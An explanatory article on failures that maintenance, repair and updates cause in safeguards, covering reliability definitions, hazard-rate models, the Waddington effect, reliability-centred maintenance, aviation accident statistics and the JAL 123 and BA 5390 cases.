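# Failures caused by maintaining, repairing and updating safeguards

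## What counts as a failure caused by maintenance

A maintenance-induced failure is a breakdown that would not have happened, or not when it did, if nobody had worked on the equipment. Such failures occur in aircraft, power stations, hospitals and computer networks. They matter most in safeguards, which are devices, programs and procedures meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Examples include a smoke alarm, an airbag, a hospital's emergency generator, and a rule that two nurses check a dose before either gives it. Safeguards decay without maintenance, so people inspect, test and repair them, but sometimes this work breaks them.

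Hobbs (2008) writes in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, that without maintenance staff, complex equipment would soon become unreliable enough to threaten safety, but that maintenance is also a major cause of failure. He compares these failures to iatrogenic injury in medicine, which is harm caused by treatment itself. Surgeons don't open up healthy patients at regular intervals to check their organs, but aircraft mechanics do something similar when the schedule requires them to take apart a working system. Factories face the same trade-off. According to *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance* (2019), a repair after a breakdown normally costs about three times as much as a scheduled one, but scheduled work can lead to unnecessary repairs and even catastrophic failures.

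### Faults, failures and idle equipment

An intervention is any work on a safeguard. For a smoke alarm, that could mean checking that its light is on (inspection), pressing the button (test), resoldering a loose wire (repair), putting in a new battery (replacement), moving the alarm away from the toaster (modification) or, if it is networked, letting it download new software. Some of this work is preventive, mostly done on a schedule, and the rest is corrective, done after a breakdown. In *maintenance* (2015), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes a standard vocabulary for engineers, defines maintenance as actions "intended to retain an item in, or restore it to" a working state. Because the definition depends on intent, a mechanic who wrecks a pump while trying to service it has still done maintenance, so it is not a contradiction to say that maintenance caused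 the failure.

Electropedia's *failure* (2020), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, distinguishes a failure, which is an event, from a fault, which is a state. When an alarm's battery drops below the voltage the alarm needs, the alarm fails, and it then has a fault until somebody changes the battery. The distinction fits software less well, and the entry excludes items that consist only of software, presumably because code does not wear out. A bad line in a program has been there since somebody wrote or installed it. Still, an update can mark the moment when a working safeguard stops working, and for most purposes that is enough to count as a failure.

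A smoke alarm is also a standby safeguard, because it sits idle until there is smoke. An idle alarm with a flat battery looks much like one with a full battery, which is why many alarms chirp when the battery runs low. A hidden fault of this kind is a latent fault. According to Electropedia's *latent fault* (2024), either preventive maintenance or a failure of the system can reveal it. A demand is an occasion when somebody needs the safeguard, such as a fire for the alarm or a puncture for a car's spare tyre. Maintenance can introduce latent faults, and they can last a very long time. A Japan Airlines 747 made more than 12,000 flights with a bad repair before it crashed in 1985.

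How fast faults build up depends on the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given survival so far. Reliability engineers adopted the idea in the mid-twentieth century from actuaries, who had used it for human mortality (IEEE, *Hazard Function*). Suppose a landlord fits 1,000 alarms on the same day, 900 still work after five years, and 18 of those fail in the sixth. The hazard rate for the sixth year is 18 in 900, or 2%. The 100 alarms that had already failed are excluded because they cannot fail again. In symbols, λ(t) = f(t)/R(t), where f(t) is the density of failures at age t and R(t) is the proportion still working at that age.

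The tenants, though, care whether the alarm works on the night of the fire. This is measured by unavailability, the share of time in which a safeguard would not work if needed. IADC Lexicon's *Unavailability* notes that some safety standards call it the "probability of failure on demand". Golay works out the simplest case in *Reliability and Availability*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). If a device has a constant hazard rate λ and is tested every t hours, a fault that arises between two tests goes undetected for half the interval on average, so the mean unavailability is about λt/2. With a hazard rate of one in 10,000 per hour and a test every 1,000 hours, or roughly six weeks, the device is not working 5% of the time and nobody knows. Golay then adds the time taken by testing and repair. If each test takes the device out of service for 25 hours,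 and one test in a hundred leads to a 60-hour repair, unavailability rises to 7%. About a third of that total is time spent testing, even though nobody has made a mistake.

Fault records can omit the time a safeguard is out of service for maintenance. An American Petroleum Institute standard on reliability data, which IADC Lexicon's *Fault* reproduces, does not count an inability to work as a fault if it occurs during preventive maintenance or other planned work. A company that follows this rule will log no fault when it dismantles its fire pump for planned maintenance, even though the pump is completely unavailable during that time.

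### The counterfactual test

A failure counts as caused by maintenance if the same equipment, in the same use, would not have failed at that time had one particular piece of work not been done. Much of the confusion in accident statistics comes from mistakenly comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the same work had been done properly. For example, a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire can have any of four quite different histories, and in all four someone could fairly complain that proper maintenance would have saved the house.

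In one, the householder did the work wrongly, putting the new battery in backwards. Golay's examples from power plants are gaskets installed incorrectly and tools or debris left inside a component. A failure can also happen when nothing is broken. SKYbrary's *Maintenance Error*, a page in an online library of aviation safety, describes a Boeing 737 that left Manchester in October 2023 with both engine air bleeds, which supply the air for cabin pressure, switched off. They had been off since maintenance, and nobody noticed when the aircraft went back into service.

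The householder may instead have fitted the new battery correctly, but the battery itself was defective. The IEC's vocabulary sorts faults by the stage at which something went wrong, and Electropedia's *fault* (2015) lists manufacture and maintenance separately, so an investigator who followed it would probably attribute this fault to manufacture. Under the counterfactual test, the replacement induced the failure, whoever was at fault, because the old battery would have worked that night. This second answer is the useful one for deciding how often to change batteries, since every change carries some risk of a defective battery, however careful the householder is.

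In another house, somebody pressed the test button every month and heard the beep, but never noticed that dust had clogged the sensor. On many alarms, the button checks the battery and the horn but not whether smoke can get in. The monthly test missed a fault that it should have found, but the sensor would have been just as clogged without the test, so the test did not cause the failure. Hobbs relates that American accident investigators reached a similar finding about the Aloha Airlines 737 that lost about 18 feet of its cabin skin in flight in 1988. They attributed the accident to the airline's failure to detect existing fatigue damage. An inspection that passes a faulty item can still do harm if the owner is reassured and cancels a check that would have found the fault, but the harm then comes through the cancelled check.

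Sometimes the maintenance was never done, as when nobody has touched a house's alarm since it was installed. This may be neglect, or it may be deferred maintenance, which is needed work that someone has put off. Missing maintenance can kill many people. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000 because part of its tail mechanism wore out for lack of grease.

Only the reversed battery and the dud are failures caused by maintenance. Enough failures of this kind might be a reason to do less maintenance. The clogged sensor and the forgotten alarm are reasons for better maintenance or more of it.

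Some cases fit the test awkwardly. If the old battery was already flat and the householder replaced it with a dud, the replacement didn't cause the failure, because the alarm was already dead. If the old battery would have lasted one more week, the dud did cause the failure on the night, but the household lost only a week of protection. The definition needs the words "or not then" to cover this case. Some induced failures involve neither a mistake nor a bad part. MIT OpenCourseWare's list of the harmful effects of testing includes ordinary wear, fatigue and corrosion from the test itself, and the fuel that a test uses up. If an emergency generator wears out a little sooner because of its monthly test runs, that is a maintenance-induced failure, but investigators are unlikely to record it as one.

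An accident can have more than one cause under this test. An Air Midwest commuter aircraft crashed after take-off in 2003. Mechanics had adjusted its elevator cables in a way that cut the nose-down travel roughly in half, and the aircraft was also overloaded and tail-heavy. It had already made nine flights with the same cable adjustment and lighter loads. On the evidence Hobbs gives, the crash probably required both the cable adjustment and the loading, so it counts as both maintenance-induced and loading-induced. Shares of accidents by cause can therefore add up to more than 100%, unless whoever compiles them picks one "primary" cause per accident.

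### What the statistics merge

Published figures rarely follow these distinctions. In one breakdown of maintenance errors that SKYbrary reproduces, 39% are installation errors, 16% are damage through inattention, 12% are poor inspection standards and 11% are failures to follow approved data. Installation errors and accidental damage are faults that maintenance introduced, while poor inspection mostly means missing existing faults. Failure to follow approved data could be either, depending on what the mechanic did instead. Hobbs also cites a 2003 report in *Flight International* that "technical/maintenance failure" had become the leading cause of airline accidents and deaths. That category appears to cover parts that broke on their own as well as parts that a mechanic broke, so it doesn't show how many of those accidents and deaths maintenance caused.

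The word "omission" is similarly ambiguous. In a Boeing database that Hobbs describes, the most common maintenance errors are omissions, meaning parts that mechanics left out or only half installed during a job, which is work done wrongly. Omissions are also the most common error in an analysis of over 1,000 incident reports to NASA's aviation reporting system, but there the typical omission is of a required service procedure, which sounds much more like work never done.

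Hospital engineers have gone further than most in classifying these failures. Wang (2018) argued for a small, simple set of failure-cause codes for medical equipment after finding that analysing MAUDE, the US regulator's database of reports on medical devices, was extremely laborious and sometimes inconclusive. One code that hospitals have used, "service-induced failure", covers work that a technician did not complete properly and new parts that fail early, which is almost exactly the induced half of the four cases. Failures from predictable wear have a separate code, which does not distinguish faults that maintenance missed from jobs that were never done. This is a smaller problem because the work did not cause the harm in either case.

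### Share and net effect

A high share of maintenance-induced failures does not show that maintenance does more harm than good, even if every failure has been classified correctly. In a made-up example, a fleet of machines would suffer 1,000 failures a year without maintenance. Maintenance prevents 990 of these and causes 15 new ones. That leaves 25 failures, the 10 it did not prevent and the 15 it caused. The maintenance-induced share is 60%, but maintenance has cut total failures by 97.5%.

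The share is the fraction of the failures that still occur that were caused by maintenance, while the net effect compares all the failures that still occur with those that would have happened without maintenance. In some variations on the example, one rises while the other falls.

| Failures without maintenance | Prevented | Added | Remaining | Maintenance-induced share | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
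| 1,000 | 990 | 15 | 25 | 60% | −97.5% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 15 | 16 | 94% | −98.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 1,040 | 9% | +4% |

In the middle row the mechanics prevent more failures and cause no more than before, but the share rises to 94% because there are fewer failures in total. In the bottom row maintenance does net harm, yet the share is only 9%. The share alone therefore cannot show whether an organisation should do less maintenance.

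The 97.5% figure can also mislead, because it compares the whole programme with no programme, a choice that hardly anyone faces. Suppose the organisation halved the number of visits, and the mechanics then prevented 985 failures and added 8. Only 23 failures would remain, fewer than before, so the visits it cut had been doing slight harm even though the programme as a whole was hugely beneficial. If the mechanics prevented only 970 failures instead, 38 would remain and the cut would be a mistake. Before the cut, the share of failures caused by maintenance is 60% in both cases, so the organisation can't use it to predict which result it would get.

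An argument for less maintenance needs a comparison of failure rates, from all causes together, under different amounts of maintenance. Such comparisons are harder to find than tallies of causes. *Two Different Maintenance Strategies in the Hospital Environment* reports inspections of 86 defibrillators and 52 electrosurgical units, which cut tissue with electric current, before a round of preventive maintenance and again six months after it. Most of the defects had gone by the second inspection. That inspection could detect defects the maintenance had introduced as well as those it had left behind, so the study provides some of the evidence needed. But a before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of maintenance from whatever else changed in those months, and this one did not test whether half as much work would have done as well. Comparing machines that get a lot of maintenance with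 machines that get little is also unreliable, because people tend to work most on equipment that is already giving trouble. The best design would randomly assign similar machines to long or short maintenance intervals and count everything that went wrong.

Even a full count of failures is too crude for standby safeguards, because an alarm that is dead for a day counts the same as one that is dead for a year. It is better to compare unavailability, weighted by how often the safeguard is needed and how much harm follows when it does not work. By this measure, an extra inspection or update is worth making if it removes more risk, by finding latent faults and renewing worn parts, than it adds through time out of service, wear and the error per intervention (the probability that a single intervention introduces a fault). All of these quantities vary with the equipment, its age and the people who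 work on it, and some change with each intervention.

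## Why failures cluster just after maintenance

If work on a machine sometimes breaks it, breakdowns should be more common in the hours after the work than later. This pattern appears in records of both wartime bombers and modern light aircraft, but a cluster of failures can have more than one cause.

### The bathtub curve

Engineers often draw a machine's hazard rate over its life as a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate starts high because some machines contain defective parts or assembly mistakes, and it falls as those machines fail. It then stays flat for a long period, when failures come from chance stresses such as a power surge. At the end, the rate climbs again as parts wear out.

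An overhaul can restore a machine that has begun to wear out. It is less worthwhile in the middle of a machine's life, when the failure rate is low and steady, because little is wearing out and the new parts and reassembly bring back early failures. Rebuilding a sound gearbox, for example, replaces an assembly that has proved reliable with an untested one.

A simple model gives the shape of the hump. Suppose a machine has a constant background hazard rate λ, the error per intervention is p, and a fault that the work introduces causes a failure at a rate of μ per hour. If p is small, the hazard rate t hours after the work is roughly

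λ + pμe^(−μt)

Suppose the background rate is 5 failures per 10,000 hours, each intervention has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, and these faults take ten hours on average to cause a failure. The failure rate is then three times normal just after the work and within 10% of normal after 30 hours. If the faults took 1,000 hours on average instead, the rate would start only 2% above normal and nobody would notice a cluster. The work would still eventually cause the same number of failures, one for every hundred interventions.

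Recorded failures of standby safeguards may not cluster just after maintenance, even when maintenance causes them, because a fault such as a badly fitted seal in an idle fire pump can go unnoticed until the next test or fire. For these safeguards, the lack of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that maintenance does no harm.

### Waddington's Liberators

Aircraft in regular use provide better evidence. During the Second World War, the biologist C. H. Waddington worked for the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines. *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) describes two squadrons of Liberator bombers at Ballykelly, in Northern Ireland, in July 1943. Only about 20 of their roughly 40 aircraft were ready to fly at any given time. The usual view was that more preventive maintenance would help.

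Waddington's team talked to the maintenance crews, watched them work, and plotted the number of unscheduled repairs against flying hours since the last scheduled inspection. Repairs peaked soon after an inspection and then fell, settling at about six per ten flying hours by the next inspection, at 50 hours. Waddington concluded that inspections were doing harm by "disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". He also saw no sign that breakdowns rose again between 40 and 50 hours.

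The lack of a rise in repairs before the next inspection is probably a better argument for a longer interval than the peak. If inspecting every 50 hours had been just often enough, repairs should have started to increase before each inspection. They didn't, so the inspections were preventing little wear that would have mattered within 50 hours. The plot doesn't show how much longer Coastal Command could have waited, because it stops at the next inspection. The peak is also slightly ambiguous. Waddington thought harm from the inspection was the only possible explanation, but crews may also have reported more small defects when an aircraft had just come back from the workshop.

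Ignizio reports that the effective size of Coastal Command's fleet grew by more than 60% after the reforms. In *Quantifying maintenance risk*, a column for AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, the mechanic Mike Busch gives the same percentage as an increase in flying hours. Neither figure measures breakdowns. Aircraft can't fly while being inspected, so fewer inspections would have meant more flying even if inspections had never broken anything.

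When Coastal Command lengthened the intervals, it also revised which components each inspection covered, reorganised the mechanics' work and wrote clearer instructions, so nobody can now say how much of the 60% came from longer intervals. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), puts "Planned Flying and Planned Maintenance" under a single heading. *Officers advanced school*, a set of air force course notes, gives the aim of such planning as the most flying hours per aircraft and per serviceman. Ignizio coined the name "Waddington effect" for the peak in repairs long after the study, in a 2009 book on factories.

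### Nowlan and Heap's six patterns

Waddington's wartime work stayed classified for 30 years, according to *Sometimes less is better*, an article from STLE, an American society of lubrication engineers. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines did not know about it when they found that preventive maintenance sometimes raised the failure rate. The US Department of Defense published their report, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, in 1978. It sorts aircraft components by how their hazard rate changes with age.

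| How the hazard rate changes with age | Share of components |
|---|---|
| High at first, then flat, then rising sharply (the bathtub) | 4% |
| Flat or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Low at first, then rising quickly to a constant level | 7% |
| Constant throughout | 14% |
| High at first, then constant or rising very slowly | 68% |

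*A Test-Bed for Measuring UAS Servo Reliability* (ElSaid, Adjekum and colleagues, 2019), a study of drone parts, repeats these shares from a 1997 textbook but gives 11% for the constant pattern, so its six figures add up to only 97%. The share for the constant pattern must be 14%, since Nowlan and Heap put 89% of components in the last three rows. The paper also describes the figures as shares of failures, but they are shares of the types of component studied.

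Few components followed the full bathtub curve, but 72% showed its early part, a high hazard rate when new or fresh from the workshop. Only 6% had a distinct age at which they began to wear out. For most of the rest, replacing units at a fixed age would gain nothing and could add early failures.

The 6% of aircraft components that wear out include tyres, brake pads and the airframe itself, so more than 6% of an aircraft's safety may depend on timely replacement. The percentages give a coffee maker as much weight as a wing spar. The shares also vary with the equipment. *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that in a 1982 Navy study about 20% of the equipment had an identifiable wear-out period, partly because of corrosion at sea. Most of the equipment had no early failures, apparently because the Navy tests and runs it in before putting it into service. If so, running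 equipment hard for a while before anyone depends on it can prevent much of the early hump in failures without reducing maintenance.

Age curves are also limited to the ages that equipment reaches, and the Navy traditionally overhauled submarine components well before it expected them to wear out. A flat curve up to the overhaul age is a good reason to try a later overhaul, but it doesn't show that the component would never wear out.

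Reliability-centred maintenance is a method of choosing maintenance tasks based on these findings. Engineers list how an item can fail and what would follow, and keep a task only if they can show that it deals with one of those failures. According to *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, replacing an item at a fixed age is justified only if the failure is related to age, its probability rises at an identifiable age, and a large proportion of items survive to that age. Where safety isn't at stake, the task must also cost less than the failures it prevents.

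Even a useful age limit takes working engines out of service. In 1974, United's records for a jet engine on its Boeing 737s implied about 552 failures per million flying hours with no age limit. Overhauling every engine that reached 2,000 hours would have cut this to 416, but it would also have sent 302 working engines to the workshop, raising total visits from 552 to 718. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much worse a failure in flight is than an extra overhaul.

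The method often favours inspecting equipment for warning signs, such as a growing crack, over replacing it at a fixed age. It also keeps regular tests of standby safeguards, including those that never wear out, because they can still have hidden faults.

### Light aircraft after inspection

Scarpazza and Hutter (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance*, looked for the same cluster in American general aviation, which is mostly private flying and flight training. Every general aviation aeroplane has an annual inspection, and those used for rental or training typically have another every 100 flying hours. Their preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, uses US National Transportation Safety Board records of accidents and serious incidents from January 2008 to November 2024.

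Counting accidents by hours since inspection would be misleading. Most private aeroplanes fly few hours in a year, so most flying, and hence most accidents of every kind, happens soon after an inspection. Ideally, the count would be adjusted for the total hours all aeroplanes fly at each point after inspection, but the official data don't include those hours. Scarpazza and Hutter used pilots' mistakes as a substitute. If a pilot is as likely to make a mistake in the fifth hour after an inspection as in the 150th, accidents with purely human causes should be spread over time in the same way as flying itself.

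Of 5,696 accidents and incidents with a known time since inspection, 983 had only aircraft causes and 579 only human causes. Scarpazza and Hutter fitted a smooth curve to each group and divided one by the other:

ψ(t) = f_A(t) / f_H(t)

Here f_A(t) is the fraction of aircraft-caused events that happened in the hour around t, and f_H(t) is the same fraction for human-caused events. If human-caused events track flying hours, ψ(t) is the rate of aircraft-caused events at t divided by their average rate over all flying. This average is the "baseline" in the results.

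| Flying hours since inspection | Aircraft-caused events, compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | +33.8% |
| 2 | +30.0% |
| 15 | +12.5% |
| 31 | equal |
| 188 | −43.6% |
| 327 | equal |
| 478 | +37.1% |

The extra risk is small in absolute terms. Single-engine aeroplanes averaged about 8.6 events caused purely by the aircraft per million flying hours, and an estimated 11.5 per million in the first hour after inspection. That is roughly one extra event for every 340,000 of those first hours.

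The ratio doesn't show, as Busch says, that a mechanic's blunder is more likely than a pilot's to cause an accident for the first 30 hours or so. He reads the baseline as the risk of pilot error, but aircraft-caused events include parts that broke on their own. There were 1.7 aircraft-caused events for every human-caused one, so they still well outnumbered human-caused events at 31 hours. His figure of 16,635 events with known inspection times is the total number of aeroplane events, including those without a known time.

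The cluster is unlikely to be due to chance. On the fitted curves, 59% of aircraft-caused events happened within 31 hours of an inspection, compared with 51% of human-caused events. That is about 80 more events than expected out of 983. If there were no real difference between the two groups, the probability of a gap this large would be about 0.1% by a standard statistical test.

Scarpazza and Hutter also report that aircraft causes raised accidents by an average of 23% over the first 200 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36%. This is hard to reconcile with their own curves, which show about 95% of both kinds of event falling within 200 hours, so the average rate over that period must be almost the same as the baseline. The 23% is better understood as measuring how much sooner the aircraft-caused events tend to occur.

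### Problems with the comparison

This comparison is valid only if pilots' mistakes are unrelated to the time since inspection. Pilots who worry about the mechanics' work may fly more carefully just after an inspection, which would reduce human-caused events and make the aircraft look worse than it is. But an owner whose aeroplane has been in the workshop for a month may be out of practice, which would have the opposite effect. Student pilots presumably make more mistakes, and their aeroplanes rarely go beyond 100 hours without an inspection, so the aircraft-caused risk would look too low before 100 hours and too high after it.

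A more serious problem is that the mix of aeroplanes changes along the curve. An aeroplane that flies 20 hours a year is never more than 20 hours past its annual inspection, and only those that fly about 300 hours a year or more reach the 300-hour point. If rarely flown aeroplanes break down more often per hour, perhaps because engines corrode and seals dry out, mechanical failures would cluster in the first hours after inspection even if inspections did no harm. Ruling this out would require following the same aeroplanes through the whole interval.

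The comparison also uses a selected group of events. Only about a third of the aeroplane events had a recorded time since inspection. Of these, Scarpazza and Hutter left out the 3,719 with both human and aircraft causes, which are 65% of the total. One example would be an engine failure after which the pilot stalls while turning back to the runway. They don't say whether a mechanic's error counts as a human cause. If it does, they would have left out accidents attributed to both a loose part and the mechanic who left it loose, and so missed many of the failures they set out to find.

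These data also cannot separate mechanics' errors from early failures of replacement parts fitted in good faith. Both count as maintenance-induced, but the remedy for errors is more careful assembly and checking, while the remedy for early failures is better parts or parts that have already been run in.

The data are very thin at long intervals. The fitted curves imply only about 46 aircraft-caused and 29 human-caused events beyond 200 hours, and about 19 of each around the minimum, between 150 and 250 hours. With counts this small, chance alone could make the ratio wrong by a factor of nearly two in either direction, so the true rate around the minimum might be no lower than baseline. The later rise is just as doubtful. Even the first-hour estimate of 33.8% rests on about 38 aircraft-caused and 16 human-caused events, and Scarpazza and Hutter give no margin of error for any point on the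 curve.

### Whether to inspect less often

Busch argues that the present rules make light aircraft less safe, because every inspection puts them back at the start of the risky period. He suggests longer intervals, such as 300 hours or 24 months. Taken at face value, the curve supports the 300-hour interval. It averages about 7% below baseline over the first 100 hours and about 26% below over the first 300, so an aeroplane inspected every 300 hours would have roughly a fifth fewer aircraft-caused events than one inspected every 100.

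But most of that benefit comes from the hours between 100 and 300, where there are few events and most of the aeroplanes fly a great deal. The curve doesn't support the 24-month limit, because the aeroplanes in the data had to be inspected every year. Someone who flies 50 hours a year would reach that limit after only 100 hours, and corrosion continues while the aeroplane is parked.

The curve also leaves out the longer-term benefits of inspection, because the accident database records only the time since the last inspection, not earlier ones. If annual inspections catch slow wear like the wear that brought down Alaska Airlines Flight 261, the aeroplanes flying today would be in good condition partly because of many past inspections. Their accident rate at 200 hours would then be a poor guide to the rate after ten years of inspecting half as often.

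Scarpazza and Hutter conclude only that pilots should take extra care in the first hours after an inspection and that better maintenance standards would probably reduce the risk. Their evidence supports both conclusions, and it's also a reason to ask whether inspectors need to take so many healthy systems apart. It isn't enough to justify a general move to 300 hours or 24 months, but it would justify a several-year randomised trial of a longer schedule.

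## Maintenance errors in aviation accidents

Published estimates of the share of aviation accidents that involve maintenance range from under 3% to 42%. *A Preliminary Investigation of Maintenance Contributions to Commercial Air Transport Accidents* (Khan, Ayiei and colleagues, 2020) gives the lowest, based on the official airline accident list of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The highest comes from *Maintenance errors linked to more airplane crashes* (Alexander, Reed and Mellnik, 2003), an investigation for the *Charlotte Observer*, a North Carolina newspaper. *An Inductive Approach to Identify Aviation Maintenance Human Errors and Risk Controls* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) quotes another high figure, from the airlines' trade association, IATA.

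Two studies cover American private flying. *General Aviation Maintenance-Related Accidents* (Goldman, Fiedler and King, 2002), written for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews ten years of accidents. *Causes and Trends in Maintenance-Related Accidents in FAA-Certified Single Engine Piston Aircraft* (Boyd and Stolzer, 2015) covers only small factory-built aeroplanes and excludes training flights.

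| Source | Accidents counted | Role of maintenance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 1,277 scheduled airline accidents worldwide, 2008–2019 | Any contribution | 2.8% |
| Hobbs | Commercial jets destroyed or damaged beyond repair, worldwide | Primary cause | 4% |
| Boyd and Stolzer | US single-engine piston aeroplanes, 1989–2013 | Cause or factor | 4.8% |
| Goldman and colleagues | 20,884 US private-flying accidents, 1988–1997 | Cause or factor | 7.1% |
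| IATA, quoted by Jiang and colleagues | 93 accidents in a 2003 safety report | Began the chain of events | 26% |
| Alexander and colleagues | 19 fatal US airline accidents, 1994–2003 | Any contribution | 42% |

### Why the shares differ

Counting only the accidents that maintenance mainly caused gives a much lower figure than counting every accident to which it contributed. Notes for an FAA safety seminar give both figures for American private-flying accidents since 2016. Maintenance appears among the causes of about 7% of them, but as the probable cause of only about 2.7%. These are one presenter's unreviewed calculations, and they rely on a word search that includes "inspection", so they may count accidents in which pilots skimped on pre-flight checks. Still, the choice of definition can probably halve a figure. Hobbs warns that the 4% in the table may understate the role of maintenance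 for this reason.

The 2.8% is lower than the 4%, even though it counts any contribution from maintenance and the 4% counts only primary causes. Part of the reason is probably that ICAO's list includes many accidents that the aircraft survived, such as injuries in turbulence, which maintenance has little to do with. Khan and colleagues also found their 35 cases by searching accident summaries for words such as "mechanic" and "incorrectly installed", so they would have missed any accident whose summary didn't mention the maintenance. Their margin of error of plus or minus 0.9 percentage points allows only for chance.

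In the same data, about 7 of 188 fatal accidents involved maintenance. That is just under 4%, close to the share for all accidents. *A Quantitative Study of Aircraft Maintenance Accidents in Commercial Air Transport* (Wild, 2023) examined 358 maintenance-related accidents between 1940 and 2020 and found them 1.7 times less fatal than aviation accidents in general. If that is right, maintenance should be involved in a smaller share of fatal accidents than of all accidents.

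Some figures also include failures that no mechanic caused. According to Boyd and Stolzer, the Nall Report, a regular review of private-flying safety, put the share at 15% for 2010 by combining maintenance errors with mechanical failures. Their own 4.8% comes from the same accident database as the FAA's 7.1%, but the FAA review relied on codes that investigators had assigned. Boyd and Stolzer searched the written causes because the codes missed many maintenance accidents and included some unrelated to maintenance. The FAA review also covered helicopters, which made up 12% of its maintenance-related accidents.

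None of these studies separates faults that maintenance introduced from faults that it missed, but Boyd and Stolzer's categories allow a rough estimate. Of 357 accidents they categorised, 24% involved faulty installation or reassembly, which are clearly introduced faults, and 15% involved inadequate inspection, which mostly means missed faults. The largest category, "inadequate/improper maintenance" (48%), could include either kind, although its most common entries are loose or unsecured nuts and badly adjusted controls. Introduced faults therefore account for roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the maintenance-related accidents, or about 1% to 3.5% of all accidents in these aeroplanes.

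### Where the 42% comes from

The *Charlotte Observer* published its investigation in December 2003, eleven months after the Air Midwest crash in Charlotte. Its reporters counted 19 fatal American airline accidents since 1994, excluding the attacks of 11 September 2001, and linked maintenance to eight of them (42%). AVweb's *Dangers Aloft*, a trade news report from the following week, attributes the figure to the newspaper's analysis. Nearly two decades later, Jiang and colleagues repeated the 42% without naming the newspaper, and gave the period as 1994 to 2004, although the article appeared in 2003.

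The eight accidents appear to include the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, which accounted for 230 of their 466 deaths. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, did not class it as a maintenance accident. If it were not counted as one, the share would be 7 in 19, or 37%. The reporters also counted Alaska Airlines Flight 261, where the problem was too little maintenance. With only 19 accidents, chance alone means the underlying share could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%.

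The newspaper contrasted the 42% with 16% in the previous decade, when maintenance had contributed to 7 of 45 fatal accidents. But the number of maintenance-related accidents had risen only from seven to eight, while the number of other fatal accidents had fallen from 38 to 11. Most of the increase in the share was therefore due to progress against pilot error, bad weather and other causes. The figures suggest that maintenance had not improved as other areas had, but they are not evidence that it had become much more dangerous.

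### Trends in private flying

Rates per flying hour avoid this problem. Boyd and Stolzer found 4.3 maintenance-related accidents per million flight hours in 1989–1993 and 3.7 in 2009–2013, a difference that chance could easily explain. These aeroplanes had 82 other accidents per million hours in the first period. The study averaged only about 70 maintenance-related accidents per five-year period, too few to detect a modest improvement.

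*Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025) reports a similar lack of progress for fatal accidents in which equipment failed for any reason. The rate in 2014–2019 was 0.99 times the rate in 1990–1995, while the rate of other fatal accidents fell. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.68, so the data are compatible with a large fall or a large rise.

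In factory-built aeroplanes, 67% of these fatal failures were in the engine, propeller or related systems. Inadequate maintenance played a part in 23% of those, and fatigue or corrosion in 60%. Many of the broken parts were crankshafts, pistons and others deep inside the engine that an annual inspection doesn't reach, and 92% of the engines had not reached the manufacturer's recommended overhaul age. More frequent inspections of this kind would probably have prevented few of these accidents. However, the study's cases came from a search for "defect", "fatigue", "corrosion" and words beginning with "separat". That search favours worn and cracked parts, and could easily miss an engine that stopped because a mechanic had left an oil line loose.

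Airlines seem to have done better. Khan and colleagues report that maintenance-related accidents fell by about 5% a year between 2008 and 2019, compared with 2% a year for all accidents, though the maintenance figure is based on only 35 accidents.

### Japan Airlines Flight 123

The rear pressure bulkhead of a Boeing 747 is the dome that closes off the back of the pressurised cabin. After a Japan Airlines 747 scraped its tail on the ground, a repair team replaced the lower half of its dome. The instructions called for joining the new half to the old with a single plate that extended under three rows of rivets. In part of the join, the team used two plates instead. No load could pass through the gap between them, so that part depended on a single row of rivets.

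The join was still strong enough to hold for years. But cabin pressure pushes the dome backwards on every flight and eases on the way down, and repeated loading makes cracks grow in metal. In August 1985, after more than 12,000 flights, the dome gave way as the aircraft reached 24,000 feet on a short flight from Tokyo to Osaka. The escaping air tore off most of the tail fin and rudder and broke the lines of all four hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the controls. They steered with engine power for about half an hour before the aircraft hit a mountain. The crash killed 520 people, more than any other accident involving a single aircraft.

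The risk from this repair was lowest on the first flight and grew with each flight, so the failure came long after the first hours following maintenance, when the risk is usually highest. The aircraft could not safely fly with a damaged dome, so Japan Airlines couldn't have avoided the accident by doing less maintenance. To prevent it, either the repair had to be done correctly or inspectors had to find the mistake later. According to Hobbs, the aircraft had six major inspections after the repair, which could each last up to 12 days and included a visual check of the dome.

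### British Airways Flight 5390

In June 1990, a windscreen blew out of British Airways Flight 5390, a BAC One-Eleven jet, as it climbed, and the escaping air pulled the captain partly through the gap. He survived. Hobbs traces the failure to a night shift little more than a day earlier, when the maintenance manager, who was short of staff, fitted the windscreen himself.

The manager took a bolt from the old windscreen, assumed that it was the right type and looked for others that matched, without checking the parts catalogue. A stores supervisor told him the correct specification, but he ignored it. Most of the bolts he chose were about 0.66 mm too narrow.

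He then had two chances to notice that the bolts were the wrong size. Their heads were too small to fill the recesses made for them, but his work stand was badly placed, so he had to stretch and couldn't see the job well. His screwdriver was designed to click once a bolt was tight enough, and it did click, but apparently because the narrow bolts were slipping in their nuts. The manual required neither an inspection by a second person nor a test with the cabin pressurised, so the bolts were first tested under pressure when the aircraft climbed with passengers on board.

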